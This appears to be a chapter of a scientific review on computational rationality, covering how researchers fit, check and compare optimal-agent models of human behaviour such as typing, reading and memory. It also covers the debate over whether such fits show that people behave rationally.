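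Amortised inference trains a neural network once and reuses it to fit each new person, much as a conditioned policy is trained once and reused for different parameter values. The modeller simulates many people with known parameters and trains this second network to take one person's data and return a probability distribution over the parameters behind them. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the true values. Fitting a new person then takes a fraction of a second, whereas Kangasrääsiö and colleagues ran 400 new simulations of the menu model for each of the seven people they fitted individually. However, the network has learned only from simulated people. If a real person behaves like none of them, it will still return an estimate, perhaps a confident one, so the modeller should first check that the real data resemble some of the simulated data.

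### People who misunderstand the task

The fits so far assume that people know how the task works. Suppose that a player's glances at the doors are right 80% of the time, but the player believes they are right only 65% of the time. If each glance is equivalent to losing 0.5 points, the player should glance once, given this belief, and will be wrong in 20% of games. A researcher who assumed that the player's beliefs were correct would conclude that each glance was equivalent to losing at least 0.73 points, and would mistake the player's low confidence in the glances for a stronger reluctance to make them.

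Varying the prize can expose the mistake if the researcher finds both prizes at which the player changes strategy. The self-doubting player should start glancing when the prize exceeds 3.3 points and start waiting for a lead of two when it exceeds 10.7, a ratio of 3.2. For a player with correct beliefs, the ratio would be 4.1, whatever price they put on a glance. Asking players how sure they are after one glance would be quicker.

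Inverse rational control is a method for estimating such mistaken beliefs along with the reward. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) call an agent rational if it acts optimally for the task as it understands it, which may differ from the real task. The method has one set of parameters for the world, which the experimenter knows, and another for the agent's model of the world, which the experimenter has to infer. Daptardar and colleagues note that inferring an agent's reward and its model together is in general an ill-posed problem, with many answers that fit equally well. It becomes solvable only if the modeller restricts the possible models enough, for instance by assuming that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about some quantities in it.

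In a later paper with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, begin by training one policy conditioned on all the parameters. The experimenter can see where the agent was and what it did, but not what it observed or believed. The program therefore starts with a guess at $\theta$ and samples 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have had. It works out the beliefs each sequence would have produced, and then adjusts $\theta$ to increase

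$$\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\Big[\ln Z_\theta\big(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t\big) + \ln \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)}\big)\Big],$$

where $l$ numbers the sampled sequences. The first term asks whether the agent could plausibly have made these observations, and the second whether it would then have acted as it did. The program repeats the sampling with the improved guess until $\theta$ stops changing. Because $\theta$ is an input to the policy network, the program can calculate directly how a small change in it would alter the probability of each action, and it does not have to search blindly. Daptardar and colleagues had used only the single most probable observation at each step, which is simpler but ignores the agent's private noise.

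Both papers test the method on a task in which an agent steers through a virtual landscape towards a firefly that flashes once and disappears. The agent has to use the flow of the ground texture to judge how far it has moved, and it earns a reward for stopping close enough to the firefly. Neuroscientists use this task with animals, but the agents in these tests were simulated, so the true parameters were available for comparison. Kwon and colleagues closely recovered these parameters from data on 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 time points each. Daptardar and colleagues could also reconstruct how an agent's belief about its position changed from moment to moment. They caution that, with real animals, finding the best-fitting model would not show that the assumed family of models describes the animal.

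*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies a similar idea to people who follow a moving target with a cursor. The model's parameters include how uncertain people are about the positions of the target and their own cursor, how variable their movements are, how much they dislike effort, and how their understanding of the experiment differs from how it actually works.

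All these methods assume that the parameters stay fixed during data collection, but rewards can change. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, let the inferred reward vary over time. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a single hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth, the inferred rewards drifted as the animals learned. A method with one fixed reward would have averaged over these changes.

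### Tracking someone's memory while they act

An assistant that wants to help a forgetful person cannot wait for the end of the experiment. It has to estimate the person's memory as they go along. Zhu and colleagues do this for the agent described earlier, which computes exact beliefs from a record that loses sightings at a rate $\theta$. They train a policy in advance for each of 11 values of $\theta$, from 0 to 1, and then use a nested particle filter. The filter keeps a weighted set of candidate values of $\theta$ and, for each candidate, a weighted set of guesses at what the person's memory now contains. After each move by the person, it goes through the following steps:

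1. It updates every guessed memory by adding the latest observation and letting each remembered sighting vanish with that candidate's probability $\theta$.
2. It computes the belief that each guessed memory would support.
3. It uses the candidate's policy to find the probability $L_{ij}$ that a person with candidate value $i$ and guessed memory $j$ would have made the move that the person really made.
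4. It multiplies the weight of each guessed memory by that probability.
5. It multiplies the weight of each candidate by the average probability across its guessed memories, $\sum_j w_{ij}L_{ij}$, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the person sees the object in the maze, walks to the junction and then turns back to look again. Under $\theta = 0$, every guessed memory still contains the object, so turning back is improbable and this candidate value loses weight. Under $\theta = 0.7$, most of the guessed memories no longer contain it, so turning back is more probable and the candidate gains weight. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible memory, and its size would grow very rapidly with the length of the record. The filter's computation at each step grows only in proportion to that length.

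Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated walkers with each of the 11 forgetting rates, running each rate five times for 100 steps. The error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, and ended at about 0.009. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for a while, because both rates lead to similar walks. The conditions for recovering the parameter were ideal, because the true rate was always one of the candidates and the filter was given the maze, the rule by which memories fade and the randomness of the walker's choices. The test used no human data, so it does not show how well the filter would estimate the memory of a person who forgets differently from the simulated walkers.

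They then built an assistant that watches the walker and knows where the goal is. At each step it can do nothing, remind the walker of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. It receives the filter's estimates and learns by RL when to help. It rarely interrupted walkers with forgetting rates up to 0.3. From 0.4 to 0.8 it gave many more hints of both kinds, mostly just before the decisive turn. At 0.9 and above it relied more on suggesting moves, since a walker who forgets at once gains little from a reminder.

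These choices are sensible, and they show that the estimate contains usable information. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the assistant with one that lacked the estimate, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An assistant that suggested the right move at every junction might have done nearly as well, depending on the penalty for interrupting. The simulated walkers also trusted every reminder and accepted a suggested move whenever they were unsure, which real people may not do.

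Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider a user who can refuse. An assistant suggests a change to a document or a program, and the user accepts it with probability

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]}},$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much better the user would find the result, $d$ is the size of the change, $g(d)$ is the burden of checking it, $\rho$ is how heavily that burden weighs on this user, and $\kappa$ is how decisively the user responds. A refusal is ambiguous, because the user may dislike the change or may not want to check it.

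The assistant learns most about $\rho$ from suggestions that the user will probably refuse. The user's response to a small change reveals little about the burden of checking, and the user refuses huge changes whatever the value of $\rho$. The most informative size lies in between, and Zhu and colleagues prove that its chance of acceptance is always below 50%. In their example, where $\Delta V = d$, $g(d) = d^2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, a change of size 2 has a 50% chance of acceptance, while the most informative change has a size of about 3 and a 17% chance.

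In simulations, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from each answer did better than one that only tried to get its suggestions accepted, provided that checking was the main obstacle. The simulated users lost only a turn when they refused a suggestion, but a real user who has to refuse five out of six may stop reading them.

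## Checking the model and comparing it with rivals

Fitting a model produces parameter estimates even when the model is wrong, so modellers then look for behaviour it predicts incorrectly and for other models that fit equally well. Some of these checks reveal much more than others, as models of typing and reading show.

### A typist with three modules

*CRTypist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a person copying a sentence on a phone. Chandramouli and colleagues use this model as the running example in their workflow. Every 50 milliseconds, a controller called the supervisor chooses where the eyes look and which key the finger presses. It cannot access the screen directly and works through three modules, each with one adjustable limit.

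The vision module sees a sharp patch about 2 degrees wide and a blurred image of the rest of the screen. To take in a key or a word, it needs the time

$$T = E_K\,[-\log f]\,e^{k\varepsilon},$$

where $f$ is how common the target is, $\varepsilon$ is its distance from the point of fixation and $k$ is a constant. A person with a larger $E_K$ takes longer to see things.

The finger module trades speed for accuracy according to

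$$(y-y_0)^{1-a}(x-x_0)^{a} = F_K,$$

where $x$ is the duration of the movement, $y$ is the scatter of the landing points, and $x_0$, $y_0$ and $a$ are constants. Quick taps scatter more, and a smaller $F_K$ means a more accurate finger. The scatter also grows while the eyes are elsewhere.

The working-memory module stores the text that the person thinks they have typed. If they are looking at the text display, the module stores the text shown there. If they are looking at the finger, it stores the key that the finger seems to have hit. If they are looking at another part of the keyboard, it stores the letter they meant to type, so they can miss a slip. The person's certainty about this text is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time since they last proofread. With $\lambda = 0.2$ per second, certainty falls to 67% after two seconds.

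Shi and colleagues trained the modules first. They then trained the supervisor on random keyboards and random values of $E_K$, $F_K$ and $\lambda$, which took about six hours on one graphics card. Finally, they chose the values of these three parameters that best reproduced the distributions of people's typing speeds, gaze shifts and backspaces. Their baseline is the model from *Touchscreen Typing As Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues, 2021), which also learns to coordinate eyes and finger but needs a hand-written description of each keyboard.

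### Predictions before and after fitting

In a prior predictive check, the modeller draws parameter values from a plausible range before any fitting, simulates the experiment and asks whether people could have produced the results. Suppose accuracy in the two-door game could be anything between 0.5 and 1, the prize is 10 points and each glance loses the player 0.5 points. About 10% of the simulated players would guess without looking, 36% would look once and 54% would wait for a lead of two. If people in earlier studies of the same game had waited for a lead of three, the modeller would know at once that the model was missing something, because that strategy is not the best one at any accuracy in the range.

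With a prize of 40 points, the same range of accuracies does include players who wait for a lead of three or four. The modeller therefore can't judge whether the range is reasonable without specifying the game. Gelman makes the general point in *Comment on Modelling in Cognitive Science* that modellers need information about the experiment to interpret their priors.

For CRTypist, the plausible parameter ranges came from earlier research. Shi and colleagues simulated typing 100 sentences with random parameter values from these ranges. The distribution of speeds had a long tail of fast typists, as it does for people, but the median with one finger was 21.7 words per minute, about a quarter slower than the 29.3 for people. Fitting can correct this, but the ranges alone would not predict how people type.

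A posterior predictive check repeats the simulation with the fitted values. The human data came from 30 people who each copied 20 Finnish sentences with one finger while the researchers tracked their eyes and hands. Standard deviations are in brackets:

| Measure | People | Baseline | CRTypist | Used in fitting CRTypist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 27.2 (3.6) | 25.2 | 28.9 | Yes |
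| Time between key presses (ms) | 381 (51) | 399 | 366 | No |
| Backspaces per sentence | 2.6 (1.8) | 1.5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Time with gaze on keyboard | 70% (14) | 87% | 71% | No |
| Error rate | 0.6% (0.7) | 0.5% | 0.1% | No |
| Gaze shifts per sentence | 3.9 (1.5) | 4.2 | 5.5 | Yes |

CRTypist matches people more closely than the baseline on the first four measures and less closely on the last two. Its advantage in speed is tiny, since it types 1.7 words per minute too fast and the baseline 2.0 too slow. The best evidence for the model is the time spent looking at the keyboard, where it is much closer to people than the baseline even though it wasn't fitted to that measure. Its most serious failure is in gaze shifts, because it still proofreads too often after fitting.

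Shi and colleagues stress that most of the model's averages lie within one standard deviation of the human average. Both models pass this test on five of six measures. The standard deviation reflects how much people differ, so it is a generous margin for an average. Even an agent that never left an error would pass on error rate.

A model can also stay within the margin while getting changes in behaviour wrong. When people switch from one finger to two thumbs, they type 12.1 words per minute faster and look at the keyboard 60% of the time instead of 70%. CRTypist speeds up by only 5.9 words per minute and looks at the keyboard slightly more, 73% of the time instead of 71%. Yet all its two-thumb averages are within one standard deviation of the human figures.

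Testing a model on more measures gives it more chances to fail if it is wrong. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, Li and Feit (2026) test their typing model on speed and errors, and also on how people check their text and use word suggestions.

For these checks, the modeller should have the model generate whole sequences of behaviour. Musslick (2025) distinguishes this from predicting a person's next response based on their previous ones, which a model can do well even if it cannot generate plausible behaviour. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* retells an example by Palminteri and colleagues in which a learner chooses between two options whose payoffs swap partway through. One model simply tends to repeat earlier choices. Another repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches after one that was not.

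The repeating model forecasts the learner's choices better because learners mostly repeat themselves. But each forecast is based on the learner's real choices so far, so the forecasts change whenever the learner switches. When the model is simulated using its own choices instead, payoffs don't affect its behaviour, and it doesn't adjust to the swap. The switching model does adjust, although its poorer forecasts suggest that it also lacks something. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2016), in *Computational cognitive neuroscience*, reviewed more than 300 studies and found that researchers had largely overlooked simulations of this kind.

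### Removing parts of the model

Removing a component from a model, called an ablation, shows whether it contributes to the match with human behaviour. The supplement to *CRTypist* describes three versions of the model with part or all of working memory removed. One lacks the estimate of how correct the text is, another lacks the fading certainty, and the third has no working memory at all.

| Version | Words per minute | Backspaces per sentence | Gaze shifts per sentence | Gaze on keyboard |
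|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 70% |
| Full model | 28.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 71% |
| No correctness | 27.9 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 51% |
| No fading certainty | 18.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| No working memory | 2.9 | 24.8 | 0 | 99% |

The typist whose certainty never fades does not look up at all. It types slowly instead, since careful taps are its only protection against errors. (The supplement's error rate for this version works out as negative, so that entry must be a misprint.)

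Shi and colleagues fitted the parameter values to the full model and kept them in the reduced versions, which puts those versions at a disadvantage. With a more accurate finger, the simulated typist without fading certainty might reach human speed, so its slowness is weak evidence for fading certainty. Refitting would be much less likely to make it shift its gaze to proofread, because it remains certain of what it has typed. The lack of these gaze shifts is therefore better evidence.

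Comparing the model with a version that lacks working memory is a weak test, because psychologists already accept that people remember what they have typed. A stronger test would replace the memory module with a plausible alternative, such as a memory that fades with each letter typed rather than with each second. The two versions would predict different behaviour for slow typists, who take more seconds per letter.

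### Pushing the parameters to their limits

Setting a model's parameters to extreme values tests whether it still behaves sensibly. With the best possible vision, finger and memory, CRTypist types 53.9 words per minute with one finger and rarely looks up. With the worst values, it types 7.6 words per minute and proofreads after every key press, as a person with an unreliable finger and memory might.

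Shi and colleagues calculate that the speeds between these extremes cover about 97% of the people in a large online typing study. This shows that the model can type at those speeds, but not that it types the way people do. The model also leaves out some people of practical interest, including experts who type without looking at the keys. People with Parkinson's disease make more errors than the reward function can accommodate, including extra letters that the finger module cannot produce. Shi and colleagues later built the model of typing errors described in an earlier section.

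A fitted value close to the edge of its range can be a warning. To represent ageing, Shi and colleagues changed only the memory parameter $\lambda$, which could not exceed 0.3. They fitted it separately to five age groups:

| Age | People (words per minute) | Model (words per minute) | Fitted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 0.032 |
| 20–29 | 32.3 | 29.8 | 0.040 |
| 30–39 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.104 |
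| 40–49 | 24.4 | 27.1 | 0.257 |
| 50–59 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 0.285 |

Human typing speed drops by 11.9 words per minute from the youngest group to the oldest, and the model's drops by 5.3. The memory parameter has almost reached its limit by the oldest group, so worse memory alone cannot explain the full slowdown within this model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge leaving out changes in eyesight and movement. They also report a correlation of −0.96 between typing speed and $\lambda$, but both quantities come from the model, so the correlation shows how the model works and provides no evidence about older people.

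### New keyboards and new people

A model can match the data used to fit it by capturing noise in them. Testing it on held-out data guards against this, but what the test shows depends on which data are held out. Predicting new trials from the same people is the easiest test. Predicting the behaviour of new people shows whether the parameters describe a population, and predicting behaviour in a new task shows whether the model has separated the properties of the person from those of the task. Chandramouli and colleagues would ideally like a model to pass all of these tests.

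Shi and colleagues trained the supervisor on 816 screenshots of 28 keyboards and tested it on 212 screenshots of 10 others. It typed 27.6 words per minute on the training keyboards and 27.4 on the new ones, with similar numbers of gaze shifts and backspaces, so the policy had not memorised its training keyboards. This test checks the solver, since it compares the model only with itself.

They also had human data for three of the new keyboards:

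| Keyboard | Words per minute, people | Words per minute, CRTypist | Backspaces, people | Backspaces, CRTypist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | 34.8 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| SwiftKey | 32.7 | 28.3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| GO Keyboard | 30.5 | 28.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

(Chandramouli and colleagues print the GO Keyboard figures under Gboard's name.) The model backspaces far too often on two of the three keyboards and types at nearly the same speed on all of them, whereas people's speeds differ by up to 4.3 words per minute. The model may be missing something about the keyboards, but people chose their own keyboards, so the variation in speed may instead come from differences between the people. Testing the same people on all three keyboards would settle this.

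New letter layouts are a harder test and required retraining the vision, finger and memory modules. On KALQ, a layout designed for two thumbs, the simulated typist gained 2.6 words per minute over the standard layout, while people in a user study gained 4.2. A design tool could use the model to predict which layout is faster, but it would underestimate the benefit.

After retraining with automatic correction, the simulated typist reached 30.9 words per minute, close to the human speed of 31.2. Shi and colleagues write that it also used backspace less. But they report 3.2 backspaces per sentence with correction and 2.4 in the main one-finger test, so either they were comparing it with another condition or the claim is wrong.

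### Scores for choosing between models

Model selection scores put fit and simplicity on one scale. A model with more fitted parameters nearly always matches the same data better, so a score has to charge for them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the pedestrian study used, adds 2 points per fitted parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds more for larger data sets:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln \hat L + k\ln n,$$

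where $\hat L$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach, $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ is the number of data points. Lower scores are again better. In a computationally rational model, $k$ should include the parameters fitted to people and leave out the thousands of weights in the policy network, because the modeller trained those on the reward alone.

AIC and BIC can rank models differently. When each pedestrian had their own parameters, the model with both noisy vision and a dislike of looming cars had a better AIC than the model with noisy vision alone. With all 280 crossing decisions as $n$, the model with noisy vision alone had the lower, and so better, BIC (1,288 against 1,291). If the modeller computes BIC separately for each person, with 14 decisions each, the model with both features has the lower BIC (1,172 against 1,228). A model with both features and one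 pair of parameter values shared by everyone had a lower BIC than any of these, at 1,105. A close result on one score is therefore poor grounds for rejecting a psychological mechanism.

Counting parameters is also a crude measure of flexibility. The Bayes factor instead compares the probability of the data under each model, averaged over the model's prior. Suppose someone who glances once in each of 100 two-door games is wrong 20 times. Under a model that fixes the accuracy at 0.8, perhaps from an eye test, the probability of this result is 9.9%. A model that treats every accuracy between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely can fit the result just as well, but its prior includes accuracies that make the result very unlikely, so the average probability is only 2.0%. The Bayes factor is about 5 in favour of the fixed accuracy.

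These scores all need a likelihood, which CRTypist lacks. Its modellers can only compare summary statistics of simulated and real data, so they have no standard penalty for complexity. This makes held-out data more important.

Any selection method can also pick the wrong model. A model recovery test simulates data from each rival, fits every rival to each data set and counts how often the method selects the model that generated the data. This resembles parameter recovery, with whole models in place of parameter values. In the two-door game, suppose one player is optimal, with an accuracy of 0.8, and another follows Busemeyer and Rapoport's shortsighted rule. At a price of 1 point per glance, both look once and open the door they saw, so no amount of data would distinguish them. At 0.5 points, they behave differently in the 32% of games where the first two glances conflict, because only the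 optimal player then still waits for a lead of two.

*Ten simple rules* tests whether model comparison can identify which of five learning models generated a data set. The comparison always identified the simplest model, which responds at random, but it identified the most complicated model only 30% of the time, because that model's noisier data sets resembled data from simpler models. Still, a win for the complicated model was strong evidence, since it was correct 97% of the time, whereas a win for the random model was correct only 54% of the time.

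Choosing one best-scoring model for a whole group may also hide differences between people. *Computational modeling of rhythmic expectations* recommends methods that let different people follow different models and estimate how common each model is. Model comparison also ranks only the models the researcher included. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* therefore treats simulation as a complement to model comparison, because it can show that even the best-scoring model fails to produce the effect of interest.

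### A reader with three controllers

*Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models reading as three nested POMDPs. A word controller chooses which letters to look at and when to stop. It sees eight letters sharply, tracks the five most probable words and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its prior comes from how common each word is or how well a language model can predict it from the context. A correct identification earns 100 points, a wrong one loses 100, and each step subtracts 0.1. Another fixation is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than 0.05 percentage points, so the controller rarely gains by stopping early.

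A sentence controller decides whether to read the next word, skip it or go back. It holds about five words in short-term memory and previews the first two letters of the next word. A text controller decides whether to read the next sentence, return to an earlier one or stop.

Both of these controllers measure comprehension by a geometric mean, which gives the least understood part the most influence. If a reader's comprehension is 0.9 for three sentences and 0.1 for a fourth, overall comprehension is 0.52. Raising the fourth to 0.5 increases the overall value to 0.78, while raising one of the others to 1 increases it only to 0.53. The best policy is therefore to go back to the sentence that made least sense.

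Bai and colleagues compared the model with several sets of human data. Most of their results are slopes, which show how much a measure changes when a word property increases by one unit:

| Effect | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Word length on gaze duration | 13.85 | 14.00 |
| Log frequency on gaze duration | −14.01 | −16.27 |
| Predictability on gaze duration | −7.83 | −21.66 |
| Word length on skipping | −0.03 | −0.02 |
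| Log frequency on skipping | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Predictability on skipping | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Word difficulty on going back | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The model's effects all go in the same direction as the human ones, and its effect of word length on gaze duration is almost exactly the same size. But the model overestimates the effect of predictability on gaze duration nearly threefold, and its effect of frequency on skipping is a third of the human one. Bai and colleagues describe the gaze results as matching in approximate magnitude, which is too generous for predictability. The model may overestimate that effect because the simulated reader uses the language model's predictions in full, while people may anticipate words less precisely.

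At the level of whole texts, the model recalled 47% of the ideas when it had high prior knowledge and 31% when it had little, compared with 45% and 34% for people. It recalled 45% of the ideas from coherent texts and 33% from less coherent ones, compared with 43% and 35% for people.

The model's match with human data on coherence is better evidence than its match on knowledge. Bai and colleagues used no human data to train the policies, but they tuned at least eight parameters to the same human averages that they then compared with the model. Two of these parameters are thresholds for storing an idea in long-term memory, one for knowledgeable readers and one for the others. The effect of coherence has no parameter of its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted thresholds are 0.838 and 0.844, so a difference of 0.006 produces a gap of 16 percentage points in recall. The model should be tested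 with nearby values, because a slightly different threshold might produce very different predictions of recall.

### Reading against the clock

Bai and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 39 adults. Each person read short texts within 30, 60 or 90 seconds, did arithmetic for 20 seconds, recalled the text and answered five multiple-choice questions. Bai and colleagues excluded seven people for poor eye tracking or outlying results and analysed the other 32. Chandramouli and colleagues advise against removing outliers without a specific reason, such as a participant misunderstanding the task.

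| Measure | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 192 | 166 |
| Words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Regression rate | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 59% | 83% |
| Free recall | 44% | 52% |

The model changed in the same directions, but Bai and colleagues had tuned four parameters to this experiment. One of them, the share of time that readers lose to blinks and similar interruptions, ended at 0.29, just below its upper limit of 0.30.

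A separate French study provides a more independent test. There, too, readers with more time made longer fixations and shorter eye movements, and looked directly at more of the content words. The model reproduced the direction of each effect, although its texts were in English and its time limits were different.

Bai also compared individual eye-movement sequences by counting the edits needed to turn a simulated sequence into a human one. By this measure, the model's sequences were closer to human ones than those of earlier reading models. Comparing two human readers of the same text in this way would show how much the model could still improve.

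### Five rival readers

For their main comparison, Bai and colleagues made five altered versions of their model. One has unlimited memory. Two have a short-sighted sentence controller, with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.99, and two have a text controller with the same reduced discount factors.

The version with unlimited memory remembered more than people do, read faster and reread less often. This supports some limit on memory, but does not show that people's memory is limited in the way the model assumes. Readers might also recall little because their attention wanders.

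The short-sighted versions are much weaker rivals. Both controllers receive their main reward only at the end, after a small penalty for each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value. With a factor of 0.6 it keeps 0.6%, and with 0.2 almost nothing. The short-sighted sentence controllers kept looking at the first few words and understood almost nothing, and the short-sighted text controllers read only the opening of the text. Neither result is surprising, and no theory of reading predicts such behaviour in people.

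Bai and colleagues also report that the agent failed to learn when they removed one of the three levels, and they take this as evidence that people read hierarchically. But the agent failed because rewards for understanding a whole text were too rare to guide individual eye movements. A better learning algorithm might overcome this problem and find a good policy without the three levels.

The three levels also weaken the claim that the simulated reader is optimal. Bai and colleagues trained each controller separately, on its own reward, and combined them afterwards. Even if each controller is optimal for its own task, the combination may not be the best way to read. For example, the word controller gets the same reward for identifying a word in an unimportant sentence as in a crucial one, so it may spend more time on the unimportant sentence than is best for the text controller's reward.

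The two-door game shows how large such a loss can be. A glancing module trained with a prize of 10 points learns to wait for a lead of two. If a higher controller uses this module in a game with a prize of 3 points, the module's policy earns 1.35 points on average, whereas looking once would earn 1.90 and a blind guess would earn 1.50. To test whether the simulated reader has the same problem, a modeller could train all three controllers together on the reward for understanding the text. The modeller could then check whether the new reader scores higher and still reads like a person.

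## What a good fit shows about rationality

Critics of optimal models argue that a modeller who can choose the reward, the prior beliefs and the limits can make almost any behaviour optimal. On their view, even if the retrained reader scored higher than the original and still read like a person, this would not show that people read rationally.

### How little optimality forbids

Always opening the left door without glancing can be optimal in the two-door game, even though it averages 5 points and the best strategy earns 7.94. It is optimal for someone who is at least 95% sure from the start that the prize is on the left, because even certainty would add no more than half a point, the amount lost by glancing once. It is also optimal for someone who dislikes each glance as much as losing more than 3 points, or whose glances are right less than 55% of the time.

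The complete-class theorem in statistics is a general result of this kind. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. *What is value* describes the theorem as showing that every admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. Several pairs may fit the same rule, so behaviour alone may not reveal which pair a person has.

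The word "admissible" matters because some strategies are not optimal under any prior. A player who glances once and then opens the door the glance did not point to wins 20% of the time and averages 1.5 points, wherever the prize is. A blind guess averages 5 points wherever the prize is, so no prior belief about the prize can make the player's strategy optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, omit this condition and write that every decision rule is optimal under some prior, which is too strong. But the condition rules out little once the modeller can also change the observation function and the penalty for glancing. The same strategy is optimal for a player who believes that glances point to the wrong door 80% of the time and who minds each glance as much as losing a point.

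Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem to people who may not be rational at all. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out what the person likes. The observer needs a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, with all its biases. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour regardless. For a player who glances once and opens the door they saw, the possibilities include these:

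| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| The prize, without too many glances | Plans well |
| Nothing | Would do this whatever they wanted |
| To do exactly what they do | Takes the most rewarding action at each moment |
| To waste time and miss the prize | Plans as badly as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when faced with such a surplus, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the second and third explanations need almost nothing more. A realistic account of human goals and biases needs much more. The fourth explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner.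 They conclude that the observer must add assumptions about people that cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

Computational rationality does make such an assumption, namely that the player plans as well as their limits allow. This excludes the fourth explanation but not the others. If the player wants nothing, every strategy is optimal, and if they want to do exactly what they do, their behaviour is already optimal. The modeller therefore also has to restrict the reward, usually by tying it to the task's payoff. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that computational rationality could in theory narrow down the possible planners, but they expect this to be extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

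Most of the models in the earlier sections do not depend on that last assumption, because they take the reward from an experiment's payoff or from a plausible wish to save time. The psychologists who fit them also have an easier problem than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows all the behaviour in advance and has nothing left to predict. A psychologist who has watched someone play for a prize of 10 points does not know what they will do for 14. Assuming that the player wants the prize lets us compute a prediction and test it. Assuming that the player merely wants to do what they do fits the past behaviour equally well but gives no prediction to test.

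### Stories written after the results

In practice, modellers often change their assumptions once they have seen the data. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, collect examples from Bayesian models, which treat perception and thought as optimal inference from uncertain evidence. In one example, Weiss and colleagues (2002) proposed that objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast because people expect most things to move slowly and rely on this expectation when they cannot see well. They acknowledged having no direct evidence for the expectation. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem to move even faster at low contrast. Two proponents of the theory replied that it would fit such results too if the prior, the probability assumed for each speed, increased at high speeds.

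The reward can be just as flexible. Goalkeepers would save more penalties if they waited to see where the ball was going, but they nearly always jump early. One analysis explained jumping early as optimal for goalkeepers who also want to look as if they are trying. Bowers and Davis find this explanation reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal as well.

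Marcus and Davis (2013) argue in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that modellers report the tasks on which people look optimal, neglect similar tasks on which they do not, and adjust the details of each model to suit its task. In a supplement, Marcus and Davis applied one published model to a closely related task and gave others priors based on more accurate or more relevant data, to test how far the original successes depended on the choice of task and priors.

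Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply to Bowers and Davis by separating models from frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions, so data can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for making models, and scientists judge it by whether those models are useful. This is a fair description of the POMDP, which no experiment could refute. But the distinction does not settle the dispute, because the critics mainly worry about how modellers respond when a model fails. If modellers always replace it with another optimal model, the failures never count against the claim that people are optimal. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis add that researchers in practice treat a successful model as evidence of optimality, even though they had to assume optimality to build it.

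Rahnev and Denison propose that researchers stop asking whether people are optimal. They describe an observer who closes her eyes and answers at random, yet counts as "optimal" because no decision rule could do better with the information she has. They recommend specifying what people see, expect and value, and how they use that information. They would test each of these equally hard, treating the optimal rule as one candidate among several.

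Lieder and Griffiths justify assuming optimality on the grounds that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation, so a theorist needs some principle for narrowing them down. A modeller who computes the optimal policy can no longer choose a policy to match the data. Rahnev and Denison's proposal would allow that choice again, and would therefore need even better evidence about the other parts of the model.

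### Adding limits until the model fits

Computational rationality also lets the modeller adjust the agent's limits. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues, for example, corrected the menu model by adding three assumptions in turn. Each was plausible, but they would have added different ones if the model had failed in a different way.

Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article raised this problem. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) consider the approach worthwhile but object that it "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". As a result, models of different mental abilities often assume unrelated limits. Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, adds that finding the real limits is slow because even the simplest behaviour depends on most of the mind.

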